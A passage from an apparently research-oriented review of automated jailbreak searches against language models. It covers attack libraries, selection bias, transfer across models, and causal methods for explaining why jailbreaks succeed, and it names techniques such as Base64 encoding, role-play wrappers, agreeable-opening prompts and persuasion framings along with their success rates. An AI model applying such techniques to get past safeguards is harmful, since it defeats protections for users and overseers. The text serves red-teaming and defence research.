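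Wen and colleagues compared this ranking with a random order. Across eight models, ranking raised the average success rate from 63.9% to 72.0% on one set of requests and from 60.7% to 68.1% on another. Keeping several skills also helped. The best single skill for each model and set of requests solved 54.0% of requests overall, while all 16 together solved 72.6%.

In a second stage, a language model analyzes the failures in each category and writes new skills by revising, combining or inventing methods. The program adds a new skill to the library if it solves at least one request that the other skills had failed to solve. This is a low bar, because a skill that works only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing if the program tries it on 100 unsolved requests.

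After this stage, success against GPT-5.4 rose from 13.9% to 62.5% on the first set of requests, but the query limit also rose, from 10 to 30. When every method was allowed 30 queries, JailbreakSkill averaged 71.1% success across five models and both sets, and TAP averaged 63.1%.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, store a program that generates attacks. An AI coding agent edits the program, and a fixed test runs each version for five minutes and gives it a score:

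S = 0.6·success + 0.1·(diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. AutoRISE keeps an edit if S rises and otherwise restores the previous version. It can therefore keep an edit that makes the attacks less successful. For example, if success falls by 0.05 and novelty rises by 0.40, S increases by 0.01.

Gautam and colleagues tested how much the agent gained from being able to change the whole program by running three versions for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1. In the last 13 rounds, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add strategies to a library, and 79% when it could edit anything. In the third version, the agent wrote code that combined techniques and chose different ones for different kinds of requests.

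Before each edit, the agent also writes a hypothesis about why the last version did well or badly. But the score measures only the edited program, so an edit based on a wrong hypothesis can still raise the score.

### The best of many looks better than it is

The top entry in a ranking usually owes part of its position to luck. Suppose an attacker has 512 scenarios that all truly succeed half the time, and tries each one 50 times independently. Most will succeed about 25 times, but with so many scenarios, a few will do much better by chance. If p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials per scenario, the standard deviation of a measured rate is sqrt(p(1 − p) / n). The highest of 512 results lies about 3.04 standard deviations above the true rate on average, so:

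expected top score ≈ p + 3.04·sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 50, this gives an apparent success rate of about 71% for the top-ranked scenario, although it is no better than the others. With 5,000 trials each, the figure falls to about 52%, but the attacker needs 2.56 million queries instead of 25,600. In a real search, some scenarios are better than others, and the bias is smaller when those differences are large compared with the noise.

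It takes less work to choose the winner from the first 50 trials and then test it on held-out requests. In this example, 500 new trials would give an estimate centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The new results played no part in the choice, so the winner's earlier luck doesn't affect them. Repeating the original requests would also remove the sampling luck, but the scenario might work better on those requests than on others. The bias returns if the attacker tests several scenarios on the held-out requests and reports only the best.

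AutoRISE's stored prompts show how much chance can contribute to a selected success. Gautam and colleagues built sets of 200 test prompts from attacks that had already succeeded, choosing the ones with the most severe answers. When they retested the prompts for the best-defended models, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The researchers attribute these low rates to randomness in the models' answers.

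Testing a scenario on held-out requests corrects its estimated success rate only for the model tested. The rate may differ on another model, and the only way to measure it is to test the scenario on that model.

### Transfer to other requests, models and updates

Libraries often remain useful on new requests. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than 4 points when Liu and colleagues tested it on requests from other datasets. But the attacker could try up to 150 times per request, so this result reflects both the library and a fresh search. Wen and colleagues tested seven of their new skills more strictly, with one attempt at each request. On the models the skills came from, average success was 36.2% on held-out requests from the original sets and 29.1% on requests from a separate set.

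Transfer between models varies much more. Samvelyan and colleagues built archives of prompts against four models, then sent each model's prompts unchanged to the other three and to GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of prompts that got at least one harmful answer in four attempts.

| Archive built against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
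| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

Prompts that broke a well-defended model often worked on a weaker one, but the reverse was rare. A high transfer rate may therefore mean only that the second model is easy to attack. AutoDAN-Turbo's results have the same problem. With the same attacker, a library built against Llama 2 7B succeeded on 27.5% of requests to that model and 48.0% of requests to Gemini Pro. Without a run that starts from an empty library on each model, we can't tell how much the stored strategies contributed.

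The success rate of an individual skill can also vary widely between target models. One of Wen and colleagues' skills succeeded on 44.4% of held-out requests against GPT-5.4, where it originated, and on none against GLM 5.2. Another succeeded on 33.9% against GPT-5.4 and 55.4% against GLM 5.2. AutoRISE's prompts from a group of models that were easier to attack worked 88% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to one of those models, but 3% of the time on GPT-5.2.

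*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that whether a jailbreak transfers to another model depends on how strongly it works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that reliable jailbreaks carried over more often between models built from the same base model. Only 4.7% of its 3,212 prompts succeeded at least nine times in ten on every model.

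A model can also change under the same name. Shen and colleagues tested their jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Average success was 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, but 10.3% on the November version. Questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded about 41% of the time on all three, so the model had not become stricter overall. The November version refused even a simple sum when it was placed inside many of the old jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI had added a defence that recognised them.

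Rewording the prompts or adding typing errors brought average success back up to between 27% and 39%, so some of what the prompts expressed still worked even though their exact wording no longer did. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found that its attack was much less effective, but still worked in some cases, on a newer model released after the researchers disclosed the attack to developers.

### What a name and a description add

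Names and descriptions let people see which kinds of attack a library covers and remove duplicates. They also let an attacker model apply a strategy to a request that nobody has tried before. When Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from published papers to a library that had stopped growing, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%.

A useful description can still be wrong about what made the original prompt work. An attacker model given "museum form" may also write a longer prompt, use more formal language and soften the request, and any of these changes could have caused the result. To test whether the form caused it, researchers would have to add or remove the form while keeping everything else the same. To test whether the name matters, they could give the attacker the same instructions under a different name. None of these libraries requires either test for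 new entries.

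## Why a record of successes does not identify their cause

A library entry can be wrong about why a prompt works and still be right that it works. That a whole prompt changes the answer is a causal finding, provided the attacker repeats the trials, uses a sound judge and also tests the request without the scenario. The attacker sets the prompt and keeps the target model, its settings and the request the same, so a lasting difference in the answers must come from the difference in the prompts. The average effect of scenario s is

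effect(s) = E[ S(x, y) with prompt T_s(x) ] − E[ S(x, y) with prompt x ]

If the target answers 30 of 40 umbrella questions when they appear in a museum catalogue, and none of the same 40 when the attacker sends them alone, the estimated effect of the catalogue is 75 percentage points. We can rely on this estimate without a theory of how the catalogue works.

Many search records leave out the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* measures both this rate and the rate under attack, and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. Overall, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 points. Across eleven hazard categories, the gap ranged from −2.64 to 15.11 points, so in at least one category the attacks drew fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests did. The rates under attack spanned only eight points, so they would not have shown most of this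 variation on their own.

A change in outcome may also be due to anything that differed between the two prompts. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four role-play wrappers on four open models. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% on plain requests and from 0% to 10.4% on wrapped ones. But for three of the models, the plain requests came with a one-line system prompt and the wrapped ones did not. The researchers therefore attribute the drop in refusals to the whole change in the prompt, and they kept the system prompt fixed when they later compared the wrappers' parts.

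### Three meanings of "why"

Asking why a scenario worked can mean asking about the prompt, the model's internal processing or its training. The table gives a possible answer to each question for the museum catalogue.

| Question | Possible answer | A test of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt mattered? | The layout as a form | Remove the form and keep everything else |
| Which internal process did it change? | The model stopped registering that the question was about umbrellas | Restore that internal signal and see whether the refusal returns |
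| Why did training leave the weakness? | No training example put an umbrella question in a form | Train a second copy with such examples and compare |

All three answers could be true together, but none follows from the others. The form might matter because it hides the topic, or because the model strongly tends to complete forms.

Peng and colleagues describe the internal process as a path from the prompt to the answer:

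x′ → c → r → y

Here x′ is the wrapped request, c is the pattern of concepts active inside the model, r is its internal tendency to refuse, and y records whether it refuses. They write the probability of each outcome as proportional to a product with one factor for each arrow:

p(y | x′) ∝ p(y | r) · p(r | c) · p(c | x′)

A black-box attacker sees only x′ and y, so it can estimate the left side but not the separate factors on the right. Suppose one scenario hides the forbidden topic from the model 80% of the time, and the model answers whenever the topic is hidden. Another never hides the topic but suppresses refusal 80% of the time. Both succeed 80% of the time.

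### Two models with the same record

The same ambiguity can arise between models. Suppose two developers each train a model not to discuss umbrellas, and an attacker sends both models the same prompts. The internal readings run from 0 to 1.

| Model and prompt | Answers given | Recognition of the topic | Tendency to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, plain request | 0 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model 1, museum catalogue | 16 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
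| Model 2, plain request | 0 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Model 2, museum catalogue | 16 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The catalogue keeps Model 1 from recognising the topic, while Model 2 recognises it, but that recognition no longer leads to a refusal. An attacker who has only the column of answers can't tell the models apart, and more trials of the same prompts wouldn't help.

The two models need different fixes. Model 1's developer could add training examples that ask about umbrellas in catalogues, labels and forms, to teach it to recognise the topic there. Model 2's developer has to strengthen the connection between recognising the topic and refusing, because better recognition would do little to help. A monitor that blocked answers whenever the recognition reading passed 0.5 would stop the catalogue attack on Model 2 but miss it on Model 1.

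Either developer could also train the model to refuse catalogue prompts without knowing why they work, much as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. That might stop catalogue prompts from working on both models. But Model 1 could still fail when some other disguise hid the umbrella, and Model 2 could still fail when a prompt mentioned umbrellas openly and weakened refusal in some other way. Asking each model whether the catalogue prompt concerns umbrellas might distinguish the two without access to their internals, but that would be a new experiment, and its result isn't in the success table.

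Real jailbreaks show similar differences. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B just before it answered successful attacks. A persona attack left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, as in Model 2. An attack that hid the request in code left both low, as in Model 1. PAIR's prompts lowered the harm signal but the refusal signal stayed active, and the model still answered.

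These profiles affected how Chua and colleagues repaired the model. They wanted to train it so that recognising harm would reliably lead to refusal. Training this connection only at the prompt would miss attacks that keep the model from recognising harm there, so they also trained it during the answer, where the harm signal reappears as the model writes. They could not have learned to do this from a count of successful attacks.

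The PAIR result also shows that a jailbreak can succeed without a low refusal signal at the prompt, so Peng and colleagues' path is a simplification. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), success correlated with changes in the routes information took through the model (r = 0.46), but not with suppression of safety features (r = −0.13). Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that different attacks may work through different concepts, so each jailbreak may need its own explanation.

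### A story that always comes with a long prompt

Finding out which part of a prompt mattered requires prompts that a search may never try, though it doesn't require access to the model. Suppose a target answers 60% of long prompts and 20% of short ones, whether or not they tell a story. The attacker's stories are all long, and its plain questions are all short. It tries 100 of each and stores the 80 prompts that succeed, of which 60 are stories and 20 are plain questions. Anyone reading the stored prompts would probably conclude that stories get past refusal.

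Without the failures, the library doesn't show how often the attacker tried each kind. If the attacker had tried 300 stories and 100 plain questions, and both had worked 20% of the time, it would contain the same 60 stories and 20 plain questions. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51.0% of the dialogues, but another of the seven families of techniques had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. Some participants succeeded by simply asking, without any technique.

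Statistics about successful conversations can also describe the attacker more than the target. The trained attacker in *PsychJail* (2026) usually succeeded on its first turn, so most of a five-turn conversation took place after the jailbreak. *PsychJail* warns that the most common sequence of persuasion techniques therefore reflects the attacker's habits rather than the target's weaknesses.

In the invented example, adding the failures back gives the correct success rates, 60% for stories and 20% for plain questions. These rates still don't show that length was responsible, because every story was long and every plain question was short. At least three explanations fit the rates. The table shows the success rate each explanation predicts for all four combinations of framing and length.

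| What matters | Short, plain | Short, story | Long, plain | Long, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the story | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Only the two together | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The search tried only the combinations in the first and last columns, where the predictions are identical. Let F be 1 for a story and 0 otherwise, and let L be 1 for a long prompt and 0 otherwise. Any pattern of four rates fits the equation

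success rate = a + u·F + v·L + w·F·L

where u is the effect of a story in a short prompt, v is the effect of length without a story, and w is the extra effect of combining them. The search shows that a = 0.20 and that u + v + w = 0.40. That leaves one equation with three unknowns, and repeating the same two kinds of prompt only makes the 0.40 more precise.

A four-cell test fills the two middle columns. The tester sends the same requests as short stories and as long plain prompts, with 100 trials in each cell. If the rates are near 20% for the short stories and 60% for the long plain prompts, then u and w are close to 0 and v is close to 0.40. The standard error of this 40-point difference is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The long plain prompts need filler that doesn't itself make the request look more acceptable, and trying several kinds of filler would help check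 this.

Researchers face the same problem with real prompts. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025) found that longer jailbreak prompts succeeded more often and suggested that the deeper instructions in these prompts expose more weaknesses. But longer prompts usually differ in other ways too. Shen and colleagues also found no significant effect of length in their collection. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) came closer to isolating length. It kept the puzzle and the request fixed and cut material from the middle of one long passage of reasoning to produce six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

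Chao and colleagues report that PAIR's role-play instructions produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks of Vicuna, but this count doesn't show how much of that success was due to the role play rather than to other changes those instructions made to the prompts.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests with and without Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The model answered 3% of them when both the request and the answer were in plain text, 9% when only the request was encoded, 6% when only the answer had to be encoded, and 34% when both were. If the two effects had simply added up, the combination would have reached about 12%, so most of the increase came from using both together.

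Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three parts of a role-play wrapper (a persona, a scenario, and a suffix with the task and rules). Without the persona, adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 points. Adding the suffix to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Each had a smaller effect without the other, so neither has the same effect in every prompt. The test also added each part whole, which lengthened the prompt, so the results don't separate the effect of a part's length from the effect of its meaning.

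Numerical settings raise the same problem. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that an attack's success can vary substantially with its template, number of conversation rounds and other settings. They recommend reporting this variation along with the usual success rate. A search that stores only its best configuration discards the comparisons that could show which setting mattered.

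### The reasons that attacker models write

Many attacker models, including PAIR's, write down why a revision should work. *ASTRA* (2025), which builds a library of attack strategies, gives a language model a jailbreak prompt and tells it to identify "the core strategy that makes it successful". This instruction assumes that one strategy caused the success and that a model can identify it by reading the prompt.

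Like the hypotheses in AutoRISE, such reasons can help a search even when they are false. When Chao and colleagues removed the instructions to write assessments, PAIR's success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%, and successful searches needed an average of 14.7 queries instead of 13.0. They suggest that writing an assessment helps the attacker reason step by step. Removing the example prompts lowered success more, to 76%.

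The attacker is explaining the behaviour of another model, whose internal states it can't read. Even models' explanations of their own behaviour have a mixed record. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), such explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behaviour, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But the study also found seriously misleading explanations, including one from Claude Opus 4.5. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers, and different explanations, for the same input.

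A more convincing explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models did better. Using rationales to guide the edits made them smaller and closer to human judgements, but less likely to change the decision.

A written reason is useful as a hypothesis whose predictions can be tested. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) treats possible explanations of its own results this way. It found a gap of 84.4 points in compliance between analytical and operational prompts about labour, but states that it did not establish a mechanism. It lists five hypotheses with a test for each. One is that particular words trigger refusal, which predicts that replacing them with synonyms will raise compliance. The gap is already partial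 evidence against this hypothesis, because both kinds of prompt used the same harm-related words. The prompts differed in both framing and persona, so the gap alone can't show which was responsible.

An attacker's note that a museum form "hides the topic" could be tested the same way. If the note is right, the form should stop working when its title names umbrellas. If the form works just as well with that title, the note is probably wrong, even if it helped the search.

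### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues addressed the question about training with two hypotheses. They call the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. In one of their attacks, they tell the model to open its answer with a phrase of agreement. Training rewards the model for following harmless-looking instructions like this one, and once the answer opens this way, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

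Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. A model may learn to read Base64 from its general training text, while its safety training includes no examples of refusing an encoded request. It can then decode and answer the request without applying its refusal training.

The evidence for competing objectives includes altered versions of two attacks, which Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 with the same 32 requests.

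| Original attack | Success | Altered version | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening that signals agreement | 22% | Opening with a simple greeting | 6% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | The same rules reversed | 0% |

These comparisons are much more informative than a list of successes, because each alteration keeps the attack's general form and changes its content. They show that the agreeable opening and the rules themselves mattered on GPT-4. On Claude v1.3, the rules succeeded 16% of the time, and neither their reversed version nor the agreeable opening ever worked.

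Comparing models gives some evidence for mismatched generalisation. The full Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the encoded text. The attack worked more often on the model that could read the encoding, as the hypothesis predicts.

But Wei and colleagues inferred a cause in training from these prompts. They had no access to the models' training and acknowledge that they could offer only "indirect confirmation". A direct test would be to train copies of one model that differ only in the range of their safety examples, or in the weight given to each objective, and run the same attacks on each copy.

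The two hypotheses can also account for the same result. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it even refused a harmless request presented that way. Wei and colleagues link role-play attacks to competing objectives. But if further training stopped these attacks, the original problem may have been a lack of suitable training examples, which would fit the other hypothesis. The fix was also narrow. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried still worked.

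Both ideas remain influential. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but describes the causes of failure as insufficiently understood. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses them to sort attacks into two types. Sorting an attack this way records how it looks to a person but doesn't test what training did to the model.

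Some studies infer these causes directly from success rates. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) argues that a narrative shifts a model's main objective from safety to completing the task. It cites success rates of 100% for GPT-4 and 33.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on misinformation requests, and links the difference to GPT-4's stronger creative training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of creative training.

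Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attacked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by combining a table contrasting good and bad examples, an expert persona, and a request that the model rate its own confidence. The table alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and all three together succeeded in five. Shida and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to resist each element but not their combination, which they count as support for mismatched generalisation.

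The table is the only component that Shida and colleagues tested by itself, so the self-rating request might have worked nearly as well alone. The table and the self-rating request together also succeeded in five categories without the persona. The table presents harmful material as educational, a device that Shida and colleagues give as an example of competing objectives. The rise from one category to five therefore fits either account of training.

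### When a list of failures is enough

A list of failures is enough for ranking models, training against known attacks, and rerunning stored prompts on each new version to check whether old failures have returned.

Even finding new attacks may not require knowing why they work. Peng and colleagues compared scenarios chosen by their effect on Llama 3.1 8B's internal refusal signal with scenarios chosen only by their success in earlier attacks. The two groups worked about equally well. Average success rates were 92.2% for the first group and 91.3% for the second on one set of requests, and 93.3% and 93.7% on another. Choosing by past success took far more computing.

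The reply is weaker when someone uses the list to predict a case that isn't on it. A developer has to know what a repair changed to tell whether it will work against a new scenario, and has to know whether recognition or refusal failed before choosing which one to improve.

Low success rates can mislead in the same way. In the MLCommons results, encoding attacks were among the least successful, at 12.0% to 14.9%, compared with 35.7% for role play and templates. According to the benchmark, the low rates for encoding may not reflect refusal. A model can't answer a request it is unable to read, and this protection disappears when a later model learns to read the code. A tester in 2023 could have correctly recorded that Base64 rarely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-4.

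## Testing explanations without access to the model's internals

A tester can check an explanation of a jailbreak by changing only the feature of the prompt that the explanation names. Suppose the explanation is that a museum catalogue works because a curator is speaking. The tester sends the same umbrella questions in the same catalogue, but with a visitor speaking. This method is called controlled variation, and it needs only black-box access.

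The feature's effect is the difference between the two success rates, averaged over the requests. Comparing each request with itself controls for the target refusing some requests more readily than others. More attempts per request make each estimated difference more precise, but testing whether the effect is general requires more requests.

### Matched pairs of prompts

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether seven principles of human persuasion also work on language models. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. For authority, for example, the speaker was a famous expert in one prompt and a stranger in the other.

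They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, or 126,000 in all. Compliance averaged 35.3% with control prompts and 51.3% with persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

These pairs show that the changed words mattered, but they are weaker evidence about the principles behind the words. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven pairs, with the same models and substances. Other wording around the request therefore changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depends heavily on how they worded the prompts. To show that authority itself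 matters, a tester would need many pairs that express it in different ways.

Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. In the commitment condition, the model first answered an easier, related question. In the published example, the control conversation has no earlier question, so the two versions differ in the number of turns as well as in commitment.

### Separating the parts of a conversation

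*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used several controls to separate effects of this kind. The door-in-the-face technique means making a large request, letting the other person refuse, and then asking for something smaller. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 questions, each asking for a critical opinion about a class of institutions. The questions were mostly harmless, so the results concern refusal in general more than dangerous jailbreaks.

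Every conversation ended with the same small request, which came alone, after a larger version that the model refused, after a harmless factual question that it answered, or after a large request on another topic that it refused. Jordan ran each of these four conversations ten times for each question. The table shows how often five of the models complied with the small request.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger version |
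|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The choice of control changes the conclusion. On Haiku 4.5, the technique lowers compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly, but seems to raise it by 13.5 points compared with the conversation that opens with a harmless question. An earlier exchange of any kind can change the answer, so a tester who used only one of these controls could easily misread the result.

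The refusals on other topics separate two further effects. On all nine models, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher after the model refused a larger version of the same request than after it refused something unrelated. But an unrelated refusal raised compliance above the direct rate only on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, and significantly lowered it on five other models. Retreating to a smaller version of the same request therefore seems to raise compliance on all nine models, while the effect of having just refused something seems to vary by model.

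The nine models Jordan tested included all three from Meincke and colleagues' study, and each of those three complied less often after answering a harmless question. An extra turn alone therefore probably doesn't explain the commitment effect, although the questions in the two studies were very different.

The door-in-the-face effect did not carry over to refused requests from public benchmarks. No model's compliance rose significantly, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions asked only for an opinion. Jordan tested this difference by having a model rewrite 265 of the refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The targets answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts. Jordan would have expected about 29 if rewriting had made no difference, because the targets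 had sometimes answered the originals.

This is strong evidence that the kind of answer requested affects refusal. It doesn't explain jailbreak scenarios, which are supposed to leave the request intact. Jordan also notes that there is no control in which the model rewords each request but still asks for the same usable answer. Without it, some of the change could come from the new wording.

### Estimating many causes at once

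Controlled variation needs new prompts for every feature. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to work out the effects of many features from one collection of attempts. For their system, Causal Analyst, they combined each of 100 jailbreak templates with each of 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts.

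The team labelled the prompts with 37 human-readable features. Simple programs measured some, such as the template's length, while GPT-4o judged others, such as whether the prompt has a commanding tone. A language model also sorted the answers into five overlapping types: harmful, warning, refusing, guiding and neutral.

Causal Analyst then learns a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the simplest version of this method, each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus a remainder:

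xⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ·xᵢ + zⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and zⱼ is the part of variable j that the arrows don't explain. Causal Analyst replaces the weighted sum with neural networks, which can represent more complicated relationships. It also combines the feature labels with an internal representation of the prompt from a separate model, Qwen2.5 7B. Causal Analyst does not use the internal states of the target models.

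Training looks for the arrows that best reproduce the data without forming a loop, since a feature can't be its own cause. The rule against loops is an equation:

trace[ (I + α·A∘A)^m ] − m = 0

I is the identity matrix, α is a positive constant and m is the number of variables. A∘A squares each arrow's strength, so negative values can't cancel positive ones. Raising the matrix to a power adds up the paths along the arrows, and the trace keeps only the paths that return to where they started. If A contains a loop, the left side is greater than 0. Because the left side changes smoothly with A, ordinary gradient-based training can push it towards 0.

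The researchers also ruled out many arrows in advance. For example, an answer type can't cause a feature of the prompt, and a feature from one family of attacks can't cause a feature from another. These rules left 628 possible arrows, of which Causal Analyst kept 213.

It found five main direct causes of harmful answers: the type of encryption, a positive character for the model to play, a background task, the number of steps in the task and the amount of background information. The same five were the main direct causes of answers with warnings, and four of them were among the main causes of refusals. One feature could contribute to both results by making harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. But the list doesn't give the direction of each effect, so a developer can't tell from it whether adding a background task makes a refusal more or less likely.

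### Does the graph show causes?

In the first of three tests of the graph, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data so that prompts no longer matched their outcomes, then retrained the system. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78. This shows that the graph depends on real patterns in the data, but shuffling destroys misleading correlations as well as causal ones. If stories succeeded only because they were long, shuffling would still remove the link between stories and success.

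The second test is closer to an experiment. The team trained a model to rewrite failed prompts by strengthening the features marked as causes in the graph. On their own dataset, this raised the success rate from 23.66% to 28.01% on Qwen, but only from 14.34% to 15.07% on Llama 3. On requests from another benchmark, TwinBreak, the success rate on Baichuan2 rose from 11.00% to 26.77%. But a rewrite can change several things at once. In one published example, the supposed extra task step was an instruction about how to end the answer, which also presupposes that the model will answer. Strengthening features that are not marked as causes would provide a useful comparison, but Pan and colleagues don't report one.

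The third test checked whether the gain came from prompt length alone. The rewritten prompts averaged about 146 tokens and the originals 137. Padding the originals with meaningless tokens to about 144 raised success on Qwen by at most 1 point, while the rewrites raised it by 4.35 points. On Llama 3, the padding slightly lowered success. So the gain didn't come from token count alone, though extra meaningful text of another kind might have worked as well.

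The larger difficulty is that nobody varied the 37 features independently. Most of them describe the template, so they stay the same in all 350 attempts that use a given template. The 35,000 attempts therefore contain only about 100 different combinations of these features, too few to separate the effects of features that often occur together. Testing more requests or more target models would not add combinations.

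The method also assumes that no unmeasured feature affects both a measured feature and the outcome. A skilled author might write templates with many steps and also choose more persuasive wording. If the wording caused the success but wasn't among the 37 features, the graph could wrongly show the number of steps as a cause. This is the same problem as in the invented example where every story was long, but here a search for causes can't separate the two features because one of them wasn't recorded.

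The seven models date from between August 2023 and October 2024, so even if the graph is accurate for them, it may not apply to current models. The judge also had instructions to apply Chinese laws and values, including sensitivity to political topics, so "harmful" covers more than dangerous instructions. The named features are best treated as candidates for controlled tests on newer models.

### Writing the explanation before the attack

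Explanations can also guide the search. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts with a problem in reusing stored attacks. If an attack fails on a new task, the weakness may be gone, or the attack may not suit the task. For example, a museum form that worked for umbrella repair might fail on a question about canopies because the developer has fixed the model, or because the form has no suitable place for the question. The tester can't tell which from the stored form.

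Mao and colleagues' method, also called Agent Hacks Agents, stores explanations that evidence could refute. They tested it on Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. They ran each program with three models on three benchmarks, for 18 settings in total. Some attacks came from the user, and others were prompt injections, so only part of the evidence concerns jailbreaks. Each round of the search has five steps.

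1. One model writes a hypothesis. It states the proposed mechanism, the failure it predicts and an observation that would refute it.
2. A second model designs an attack to test the hypothesis.
3. The agent faces the attack in an isolated environment, and the benchmark's judge records whether it did something harmful.
4. A third model, the reflector, reads the record of the agent's messages and actions and labels the hypothesis confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.
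5. If the attack revealed a new pattern, the reflector writes it up as a concept, including the condition that makes the attack possible. The program then updates its store of concepts.

For example, one concept is that an agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of proof. The enabling condition is that nothing else checks the user's authority before a privileged action. Evidence that the agent verified ownership would count against this explanation.

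The program fixes the mechanism and the observation that would refute it before the attack, so the explanation can't be made up afterwards to fit a success. The reflector writes down the enabling condition only after it has the result, so this condition could more easily be fitted to the result, but later tests of the same concept can still check it.

According to Mao and colleagues, a failed reuse now means either that the condition is absent or that the explanation is wrong. The attack may also be badly written, because a model writes a new one for each task. The stated condition narrows down the reasons for a failure, but the tester still has to check that the attack carried out the idea.

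### How an explanation earns its place

The program promotes a concept, which makes it available for later attacks, if the reflector has confirmed it at least three times and

(confirmed + 1) / (observed + 2) ≥ 0.6

"Observed" counts only tests that ended in confirmation or falsification, not inconclusive ones. The added 1 and 2 are equivalent to starting each concept with one imaginary confirmation and one imaginary falsification, so that a few early results don't produce an extreme score. At least one confirmed test must also have ended in a harmful action.

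| Confirmed | Observed | Score | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | No, fewer than three confirmations |
| 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4/7 = 0.57 | No |
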